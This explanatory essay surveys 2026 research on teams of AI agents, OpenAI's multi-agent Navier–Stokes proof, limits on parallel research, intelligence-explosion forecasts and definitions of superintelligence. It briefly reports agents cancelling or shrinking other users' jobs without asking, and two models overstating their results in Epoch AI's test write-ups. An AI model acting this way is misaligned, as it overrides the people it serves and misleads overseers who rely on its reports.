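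The main cause seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1960s, when experiments showed that bystanders are slower to help in an emergency if others are present. Each programmer agent worked on its own part, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, or to fix it once they noticed. The share of cases caught was 24 points higher for single agents than for teams overall, but only 4 points higher when Srinivasan and colleagues compared runs that were alike in these three respects. The link between these behaviors and the gap was much weaker in the news task.

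Most of the obvious remedies didn't reliably work. The researchers tried a group chat, several kinds of peer review, and telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety, which left open who should act. It worked better to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before work began. With both measures, teams caught slightly more cases than single agents.

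The other study, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), compared a single coordinator acting for all users with teams in which each user had their own agent. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for a team whose agents could send messages and 7% for a team whose agents could not.

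Larger teams often did less. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of four took any action, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. That is an average of between two and three active agents in the small teams and fewer than two in the large ones. Agents built on some other models interfered too much with one another's work. About four to seven times per run, they cancelled or shrank one another's jobs without asking. Those runs usually had better overall results, though the results may have been worse for the users whose jobs were cancelled.

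In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients. With four of the five models, teams that couldn't send messages did as well as or better than teams that could. With Opus 5, teams without messaging succeeded 81% of the time and teams with it 70%. The teams without messaging could still read and write shared patient notes, so an agent who opened a patient's record could see what others had left there without needing a message from them. This is stigmergy, as in Grassé's termites.

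Simple instructions also helped greatly here. Paliskara and colleagues told agents to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information even if it came from another caller, and to book before ending the call. The teams' success rate with Opus 5 rose from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. The coordinator had not received these instructions, so the result doesn't show that teams are better. But the improvement suggests that much of the teams' failure came from unclear priorities, which are easier to fix than a lack of ability.

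### The same conditions as for people?

According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, communication between agents can improve accuracy when they have different information, have a reliable outside check on their answers, or are different models that make different mistakes. Human groups benefit from the same conditions. Laughlin's students cracked letter codes faster together partly because each proposed sum got a definite answer. In the Google and MIT study, coordinated groups did best at financial analysis, where agents could divide up the reading and a coordinator could check their numbers.

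Agents also waste these opportunities much as people do. In a hidden-profile puzzle with four candidates, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave all five agents in a group some facts that favoured a wrong candidate, and divided the facts that favoured the right one among them. A single agent with all the facts was right 92.5% of the time. The group was right 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The agents mentioned all the facts that only one of them had in just 6% of the puzzles. When all five agents favoured the same wrong candidate, an agent changed its mind 4.4% of the time, compared with 63% when it received irrelevant messages from other puzzles instead. Groups that received these irrelevant messages were right 24.8% of the time, about as often as guessing. Discussion was still better than no communication, since a vote among five agents who never talked was right only 7.7% of the time.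 The agents ran on a small model, and larger ones may share more information.

People often have to work in groups because no one person can take in everything the others know. An AI agent can often read what the others have read, and in that case a single agent is usually better. A group still makes sense if the material is too long for one agent to use well, if users don't want to share their information with a common agent, or if the work is urgent. Comparisons with equal token budgets don't account for speed, since ten agents working at once may finish in a fraction of the time one agent would need for the same number of tokens. A proof that about 10,000 agents produced together is impressive for its speed, even if nobody knows whether one agent could have found it eventually.

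## What adding AI researchers does for the pace of research, 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published the 10,000-agent proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to fluids such as air and water. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that such a flow can break down. A smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can produce a vortex that shrinks and speeds up until the equations fail, although its energy stays finite.

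### How OpenAI organised the agents

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, so they tried the model on all the open ones and a few other problems. The agents worked in groups of various sizes and could message others in their group. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that fluid flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down.

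Nearly 100 agents solved a similar problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction), in about 50 hours. This early success led OpenAI to move agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. It showed them the Euler solution and later gave them a further-trained version of the model. It also used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group for new prompts. In TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compares this to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups".

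A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof after 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, took another 17 hours to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and verify it.

The 10,000 agents sent 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes and wrote about 130 billion tokens. On average, each agent sent 270 messages, or one every 20 minutes, and wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message it sent, so the agents spent most of their effort working alone. Most messages probably reached only a small part of the group, because it would have taken 27 billion readings for every agent to read every message.

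OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million.

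### Whose ideas the agents used

The rumour turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They had spent about a year on related problems with help from several companies' AI models, including OpenAI's. Scientific American reports that progress was slow until 15 August, when they proved that the Euler equations can break down if a force acts on the fluid. They had not solved Navier–Stokes. After word of their progress reached OpenAI, they rushed out their results 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement.

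Buckmaster's statement appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have seen and used the pair's unpublished work, which the pair had done partly with OpenAI's models. OpenAI denied this, saying that nobody involved, human or AI, saw the work before its release and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the wider worry about whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished discoveries.

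OpenAI pointed out that the proofs differ greatly and that its Euler result needs no outside force. This is good evidence against copying a finished proof, but weaker evidence against picking up a useful idea. The timing doesn't settle the matter either, because OpenAI began training the model two weeks after the pair's breakthrough.

Both teams owed a lot to other people. As Quanta Magazine explains, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Spain had developed a way to build a singularity from an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution by itself. Their remaining difficulty was that the prize problem requires a smooth force, and the force needed to drive their combined flow was not smooth. The AI-assisted teams overcame this. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two Spanish mathematicians the heroes of the story.

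Even the rumour was useful, because it encouraged OpenAI to spend millions of dollars on problems that might otherwise have seemed hopeless. The agents were fast partly because they built on other people's work, as Amundsen did when he learned from the Netsilik.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an even more famous problem, posed in 1859, about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), from the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that he found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. He guided the approach at first, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

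The proof filled 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Five days after the first release, a version of 76,000 lines appeared. Michael Rubinstein checked and confirmed the shorter version in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The first version was more than 200 times as long, so the amount an AI writes is a poor guide to how much writing a result requires.

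These two proofs don't show that one person with an AI can do as much as 10,000 agents. "Claude" can refer to one copy or to thousands working at once, so the Riemann proof may have taken more than one agent. The models and problems also differed, and the proofs came eleven weeks apart, a long time at the current rate of progress.

The Navier–Stokes proof is no better as a test of whether using more agents helps. OpenAI did not give the same problem to ten agents or a hundred for comparison, and it changed the model, the prompts and the number of agents during the attempt. More than half of the tokens went to other problems, and the only other solution OpenAI announced from the effort was for Euler. The proof shows that a very large group of agents can do work of this difficulty, but not how much the group's size contributed.

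### How much faster is a larger group?

Suppose the pace of research is proportional to Nᵏ, where N is the number of agents. If k is 1, doubling the number of agents doubles the pace, and if k is 0, extra agents make no difference. Going from 10 agents to 10,000 multiplies the pace by 1,000 at k = 1, by about 32 at k = 0.5, and by about 5.6 at k = 0.25.

The table shows how long smaller groups would have needed to find the Navier–Stokes proof under each assumption, given that 10,000 agents took 88 hours.

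| Number of agents | k = 1 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88 hours | 88 hours | 88 hours |
| 1,000 | 37 days | 12 days | 6.5 days |
| 10 | 10 years | 4 months | 3 weeks |
| 1 | 100 years | 1 year | 5 weeks |

If k was close to 1, a small group could not in practice have found the proof. If k was 0.25, most of the achievement is due to the model, and a patient user could have had the proof from one agent by early October. These figures assume that a small group would eventually find the proof, which may be false if no single agent can keep track of all the necessary ideas.

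### Trammell's ceiling

Phil Trammell, the head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, thinks that even a formula like Nᵏ is too generous for very large groups. His argument in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) starts from the difference between production and research. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can double its output. But a second research team might repeat the first team's work, and two copies of a blueprint are worth no more than one.

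Duplication gets worse as a group grows. Suppose a problem has 1,000 promising approaches and each agent picks one at random. A hundred agents will try about 95 of them and a thousand will try about 632. Ten thousand will try practically all 1,000, which is only 58% more approaches for ten times as many agents. Agents that coordinate can avoid this waste until they run out of approaches. Copies of one model tend to favour the same ideas, so they are likely to do worse than agents picking at random, just as a crowd does worse when its members' errors are correlated.

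In conventional models of research, progress slows as ideas become harder to find and speeds up as more researchers look for them. In 2025 the research organisation Forethought used such a model to ask what would happen if AI did all the research on AI software. It found that software had probably improved faster than the research effort behind it had grown. Better software lets the same computers do more research, which can improve the software further, so this feedback could be strong enough to speed up progress even without new chips.

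Trammell objects that in these models, progress can be as fast as you like if there are enough researchers. He imagines a team of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join the team today, they won't succeed within ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

He therefore adds "parallelization technology", meaning anything that helps people or machines divide research, do the parts at the same time, and combine the results. For example, an accurate simulator would let the factory's engineers test many changes at once. The useful research effort is then the smaller of the effort available and the effort that current tools can put to use. If tools can use only 1,000 agents and k is 0.5, going from 10 agents to 10,000 multiplies progress by 10 instead of 32, because the last 9,000 agents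 add nothing.

One of Trammell's examples is Anthropic's "agent teams", a system for running several agents on the same program. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a processor. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000, and the resulting 100,000 lines of code could compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. This work was easier to divide up than a search for an idea that nobody has had, because people have written many C compilers, so the goal was clear and the agents could test each part.

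### Three ways growth could go

The pace of progress after AI takes over AI research depends on how quickly this ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, it never matters, and the conventional prediction stands. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than ideas get harder to find, progress accelerates, but less sharply. If it rises only as fast as ideas get harder to find, AI may speed up growth without making it accelerate indefinitely.

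A made-up example shows how much these cases can differ. Suppose each doubling of software quality lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, but also makes the next doubling 1.2 times as hard. Suppose also that k is 0.5 and that the first doubling takes a year, with as many researchers working as current tools can use.

| Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of quality | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
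|---|---|---|---|
| 100% or more | 12 months | 6.2 months | 2.7 months |
| 60% | 12 months | 9.7 months | 7.5 months |
| 44% | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |

With a 60% rise, for instance, the usable researchers work √1.6 ≈ 1.26 times as fast on a task 1.2 times as hard, so each doubling takes about 5% less time than the one before. Mathematically, software quality becomes infinite after almost twenty years, or in less than seven with a 100% rise. Physical limits would prevent this in both cases, but people would have much less time to react with the 100% rise.

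We can't determine which case applies from past growth. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than the difficulty of using them all has, so history contains little evidence about what happens when researchers are plentiful.

He gives two reasons to expect a ceiling in AI research. The first is that experiments take time even with unlimited computers, because many calculations have to wait for earlier ones. In *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, Chai (2026) simulates tasks as networks of steps in which each step can begin only when the ones it depends on are complete. If a project has 100 one-hour steps and its longest chain contains 20 of them, one agent needs 100 hours and a group of any size needs at least 20. Chai scores groups on the share of steps they finish and on the most valuable step they reach, and a group can improve greatly on the first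 without improving on the second.

The other reason is coordination. A million AI researchers have to choose different plans and learn from one another's results. Trammell expects this to be much easier for copies of an AI than for people. Replacing people with AI could therefore produce a large, one-time rise in the ceiling.

Trammell doesn't claim that the ceiling will prevent an intelligence explosion. AI could also speed up research without adding agents, by getting better at choosing which experiments to run. Copies of today's models think too much alike, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he expects developers to learn to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

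He also proposes giving groups of increasing size the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in the same time. Because every group would start from the same point, researchers could separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how fast the ceiling rises.

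### Naam's case against large groups

Ramez Naam, who in 2010 called Intel a superintelligence that improves itself, argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that adding agents solves many problems faster but does much less to make harder problems solvable. He finds that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as agents are added and may stop altogether.

He finds that the gains measured in experiments are far smaller than those assumed in studies that predict an intelligence explosion. Other experiments support his finding for small groups. The average group in Google and MIT's comparison did no better than a single agent with the same budget, and a vote among 16 copies of a small model did about as well as a debate among five. But these experiments used short tasks and small budgets. They show that adding agents often fails to help, not that 10,000 agents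 could never be arranged to solve a problem that ten could not.

Naam also extends his curves to a billion agents. Going from one agent to ten is one factor of ten, while going from one to a billion is nine, so a small error in the slope would make an enormous difference to the estimate for a billion agents. He accepts that there is less experimental data than he would like and that better ways of dividing up problems could change his conclusions.

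His most striking figures come from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If experiments grew as a power of tokens, the exponent would be about 0.1. This does not measure k for agents, because OpenAI's researchers may have lacked the chips to run more experiments, in which case extra thinking would not have increased the count. They may also have used the tokens to choose better experiments rather than run more. The figures do show that a huge increase in AI activity can produce a small increase in one important kind of work.

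The best reply to Naam is that faster AI research can also expand what AI is able to do. A group that finds improvements sooner can train a better model sooner, and that model may solve problems the old one could not. Naam had answered this argument a month earlier. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He could be right about the effect of adding more AI researchers and wrong about this feedback, or the reverse, because the strength of the feedback also depends on how much each agent improves.

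Better models may also gain more from working together. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes a hidden-profile experiment by Anthropic with groups of four agents. Groups of agents from most model families were right 17 to 36% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time. Nobody knows why, but a limit measured on one generation of models may not apply to the next.

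The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essays on his blog, doubts that the question matters much in practice, because the models keep improving with or without large groups. Smith (2026), *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, also summarises work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had accelerated but that each further gain cost more. Both findings can be true because companies have been spending more each year. The acceleration might not last if their spending levelled off.

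### Is AI research like mathematics?

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) predicts that AI will transform AI research as suddenly as it transformed mathematics. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. He argues that AI research mostly rewards persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring areas, and that researchers can check the results, as they can in mathematics. AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years wherever it could practise on problems with checkable answers.

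This comparison, like the one with Go, fits some parts of AI research better than others. Lean verified the Navier–Stokes proof in less than a day, but it can take weeks to find out whether a training method that works on a small model also works on a large one.

Epoch AI tested something close to Patel's prediction in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups, which is a serious problem in a field with no equivalent of Lean to check them. Two newer models did better, though they already knew of the human method and still didn't fully solve the task.

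This was a hard standard because Epoch AI chose a method that had succeeded. Most human researchers trying to invent a new training method with the same budget would probably fail too. The test is good evidence that those two models could not replace the best researchers, but it does not show whether they could speed up research by doing the routine parts.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

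Direct evidence of a speed-up has to come from inside a company, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three months looking for it at Anthropic. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR rules out faster growth in training computation as the cause and guesses that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. If so, Anthropic's pace would have risen to about 1.2 times its earlier level without AI's help, and AI multiplied that by about 1.7.

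Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI agents, which were not yet good enough to help much. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from training models to reason a year later. A one-off improvement in training should leave progress at its new, faster rate, while AI that keeps getting better at research should make it accelerate again.

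Anthropic also reported that it was producing about eight times as much code in the spring of 2026. METR's Thomas Kwa argued, in an analysis that some of his colleagues dispute, that this need not mean eight times as much research. Suppose a researcher used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, the researcher could finish only twice as many projects and would need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that people now write code for things that were not worth the effort before.

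Raising 8 to the power of 0.25 gives 1.7, the same as AI's contribution in METR's estimate. That would fit a k of 0.25 if code were a good measure of research labour, but Kwa's argument is a reason to doubt that it is.

A different kind of evidence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A model's loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct token, so raising that probability from one quarter to one half lowers the loss from 1.39 to 0.69. In November OpenAI published the average loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that this loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the amount of training, would suggest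 that the decline should slow.

Anthropic replied with its own loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss doesn't depend on the later stage of training in which models learn to reason through problems. So the fact that reasoning training arrived late may explain Anthropic's faster progress in 2025, but it can't by itself explain the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026. Something else improved, such as the training data or the methods. We can't tell from the curve whether AI found the improvements, how many agents took part, or how much a lower loss on code helps a model do research.

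### Forecasts

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts for advanced AI much earlier. Every forecaster in the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

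Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Patel cites METR's assessment of Anthropic to make the same point. Confident forecasts that rest on similar evidence are worth less than the same number of independent ones, because one mistake about the speed-up could make them all wrong.

People who have studied the question closely still disagree, though less than one might expect. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the researcher Ege Erdil how likely it is that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and Erdil at about 20%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil predicts that AI in 2027 will be able to beat any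 video game on the Steam store and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed.

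## Whether superintelligence means exceeding a whole society, 2014 to 2026

Whether Kokotajlo's forecast of superintelligence in 2027 can be judged correct depends on what the machine has to be better than. Good compared his ultraintelligent machine with any one man. Some later writers compare AI with groups of people, and the most demanding definitions compare it with groups that have never existed.

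### From the best brain to the best group

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. It could be one computer or a network of them. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they "are not intellects" and because they do many things worse than one brain does, such as holding a real-time conversation. The second reason is better, since Bostrom didn't explain why a network of computers could be an intellect but a network of people could not.

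*Superintelligence 5* summarizes the three forms of superintelligence that Nick Bostrom described in his 2014 book. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and it improves when it gains members or organizes them better. Each form is best at different tasks, but any of them could eventually build the other two.

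Bostrom set a higher bar for collective superintelligence, which has to vastly outperform every group and individual that existed in the early twenty-first century. He thought humanity today might already be close to superintelligent by Pleistocene standards.

This makes the label depend on how a system works inside. Suppose two AIs each do as much work as a company of 50,000 people. One is a single, extremely fast mind, so it counts as a speed superintelligence. The other is 50,000 copies of an ordinary mind, and it doesn't count because it matches an existing group without vastly outperforming it.

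Morris and colleagues (2024) proposed five levels of AGI, which Genewein and colleagues used as a starting point. At the level called "Competent", an AI matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. At the highest level, it outperforms individual experts. An AI could therefore reach the top of the scale and still perform worse than a good team. On many problems this would make little difference, because most human groups do worse than their best member. It would matter for work such as designing an airliner, which no expert can do alone.

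Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares used both comparisons in 2025. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls an AI "superhuman" if it is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and working out what is true. It calls an AI "superintelligent" if individuals and "real-world groups of humans" can't compete with it in any practically important domain. The book's introduction refers to AI smarter than humanity collectively. That is a higher standard, because real-world groups waste much of what their members know. A machine could beat every government and company as they operate today and still fall short of what eight billion people could do if they cooperated well. Readers can easily miss the difference, because the book also mostly uses "superhuman" and "superintelligent"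 interchangeably.

| Definition | What the AI has to exceed |
|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any one person |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains in practically every field |
| Bostrom's collective form, 2014 | Every group and individual of the early twenty-first century, by a wide margin |
| Morris and colleagues' highest level, 2024 | Individual experts |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, "superhuman", 2025 | The smartest individuals |
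| Yudkowsky and Soares, "superintelligent", 2025 | Individuals and real-world groups |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Ideal groups of tens of thousands of experts with the technology of 2010 |

### Why the bar has a date

Genewein and colleagues write that a superintelligence must reliably outperform a well-coordinated group of tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology, textbooks and education of 2010. It must do so on virtually all tasks, and perhaps ten times faster.

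If "tens of thousands" means 20,000 to 90,000 people, the group puts in 200,000 to 900,000 person-years, or 5,000 to 22,500 forty-year careers. The AI would have about one year to outperform the group. OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes took 10,000 agents 88 hours, or 880,000 agent-hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 440 person-years, about 0.2% of the group's minimum of 200,000. But an agent may get much more or much less done in an hour than a mathematician does, so we can't tell from hours alone how close that system came to outperforming the group.

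The date is there because people become more capable as their tools improve. If they could use any technology they invented, they could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem for them. No machine could then exceed people, because whatever it achieved would count as something people can do.

Genewein and colleagues think that experts starting with the technology of 2010 could not take this shortcut within ten years. That is plausible because computing was much more expensive then. By their estimate, the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold each year, or roughly 650-fold from 2010 to 2026. Training a model that costs $100 million today would have cost about $65 billion at 2010 prices. However, tens of thousands of experts might have found more efficient training methods much sooner than the real field did, so starting in 2010 makes the shortcut unlikely but not impossible.

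A fixed date also has a drawback. People in 2026 have AI tools that nobody had in 2010, so a system could pass the test and still be less capable than the society around it. The comparison is also hypothetical, since nobody has assigned 20,000 mathematicians to one problem for ten years. AI settled the Navier–Stokes question after mathematicians had wondered about it for some 90 years, but we don't know whether such a group would have settled it.

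They also considered a definition with no date. An AI would be superintelligent if it performed virtually the same alone as with a large group of people. This is at least as hard as beating the group. In principle, the people can ignore the AI, so the partnership can do as well as they would alone. An AI that matches the partnership by itself must therefore be at least as good as the people using their latest tools.

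Genewein and colleagues call this alternative "human obsolescence" but prefer their version that specifies a date, partly because the name could mislead readers. Even if people could add no useful thinking, someone would still have to decide which results are worth having. An AI might design a town better than any planner, but the residents would still be the ones who know whether they want a bigger park or a shorter commute.

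### Do we already have superintelligence?

The economist Glen Weyl, of Microsoft Research, thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. In a November 2025 talk, reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he gave corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples, because they have "capabilities that humans do not have on their own". DeLong's *What Is Man That Thou Art Mindful of Him?* makes the same claim about humanity's collective brain.

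By that standard, superintelligence is very common. Two people can carry a sofa or crack a code that neither could manage alone. Bostrom required superiority in practically every field, and no company or religion comes close to that. Weyl uses the word differently, so his examples don't refute the claim that superintelligence doesn't exist yet.

His account of what makes a society capable is more useful. He emphasizes common knowledge, which is what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Suppose 100 people can all see that the emperor is naked, but each will say so only if she expects at least 50 others to agree. If nobody knows what the others think, everyone stays silent. Then a child laughs, and each person can see that the whole crowd has heard. The crowd can now act, even though nobody has learned anything new about the emperor's clothes. The silent groups in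 the T-shaped puzzle may have failed for a similar reason, if people pulled the way they expected others to pull.

A society can therefore become less capable while its members know as much as before. According to the Columbia Data Science Institute, Weyl told an audience there in December 2025 that Chinese government commenters flood social media with distraction and division to break up shared understanding. As a remedy, he pointed to Community Notes, a system that adds a note to a post only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful. If coordination matters this much, "smarter than society" is a vague standard, because the same people can be much more or less capable as a group depending on how they communicate.

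Weyl also argues that AI systems built apart from people are dangerous because they lack the feedback that keeps a society stable. He argues that they are less useful too, because they play no part in how people work. The claim about usefulness looks weaker after 2026. OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes proof mostly by working with one another, although people chose the problem and supplied earlier ideas.

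### Will the next leap be social?

Evans and colleagues agree with Weyl that human intelligence is collective, and conclude that the next intelligence explosion will be too. They reject the idea of one enormous mind improving itself. In their account, earlier leaps came from new kinds of social unit: larger primate groups, then language, then writing, law and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who recorded grain deliveries didn't understand what the accounts did for the whole economy, so the system was in that sense more intelligent than he was.

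They expect billions of people to work with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. An agent facing a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work, and combine the results. The copies could do the same with their parts. Developers should therefore put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge or a juror does, whoever fills the role, and groups of agents might need similar rules.

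The history only partly supports them. Writing and law did extend what people could do without changing their brains. But the primate research that Evans and colleagues cite links larger groups to larger brains, so in that case individuals seem to have changed along with their societies.

Experiments with AI agents also have not yet shown that social organization is the main source of progress. Groups of agents did about as well on average as single agents with the same budget, and the two million agents on MoltBook mostly ignored one another's posts. Evans and colleagues could fairly answer that these groups had poor institutions, which is the problem they want researchers to solve. Their case would be stronger if better institutions improved results more than a better model did.

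Whether the next leap is social is also a separate question from whether AI will surpass society. Genewein and colleagues allow a superintelligence to consist of millions of copies acting in parallel, and they imagine AI societies ranging from a tightly unified collective to a market of varied specialists. Any of these could pass or fail their test for superintelligence.

The network scientist Petter Holme admires Evans's work but doubts the analogy with human society. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, he points out that groups also produce collective stupidity. He suggests that collective intelligence may have outweighed it for long enough to create the knowledge in AI's training data, but that the two may now cancel out, which would leave both people and AI agents stuck. He doesn't claim to know that this has happened. He wants researchers to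 find out before building further, and to stop arguing from analogies with human society, since developers may take AI in quite different directions.

Holme's evidence includes the falling returns to academic research. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about as much. If so, total output stayed roughly constant. The commenter blamed poor organization, saying that scientists can't read most of what others publish.

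A physicist in the same discussion argued instead that the problems had become harder. The first paper on graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon, described putting a sheet on a base, attaching a few wires and measuring how it conducted electricity. Some years later, a publishable experiment required stacking two sheets with a layer of boron nitride between them, placing wires at exact points, and removing the base without damaging anything. The physicist had done one of the simple experiments, which would no longer count as new research. Falling returns of this kind don't show that groups have become less intelligent.

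AI's recent mathematical proofs also count against a general wall, though not against Holme's advice about analogies. He is right that greater ability may not improve a group's decisions. Bostrom made the related point, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom*, that a society with more collective intelligence isn't necessarily wiser or better off.

### What corporations lack

Corporations are a good test of Weyl's claim because they have goals, staff and some ability to act as one. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* compares them with Bostrom's three forms and finds them closest to the collective one. A company can develop a smartphone or run thousands of coffee shops, but no number of people could write an operating system in a minute.

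In *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, explains this limit by distinguishing throughput (how much work gets done in a given time) from latency (how long one piece of work takes). A disk sent by post can deliver more data per day than a slow internet connection, but the first bit takes days to arrive. Miles argues that corporations have superhuman throughput but react no faster than people, and usually more slowly. If someone steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee can react at once, but no faster than anyone else. The company may have planned for theft better than she could have, but the planning took months or years.

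Miles also asked how much better a group's best idea is than one person's. In his model, the quality of a person's ideas follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the group always picks the best suggestion. The table shows the results these settings should give. The figures he mentions, about 125 for 100 people and about 135 for 1,000, are too low.

| People who each suggest one idea | Average quality of the best idea |
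|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 8 billion | 228 |

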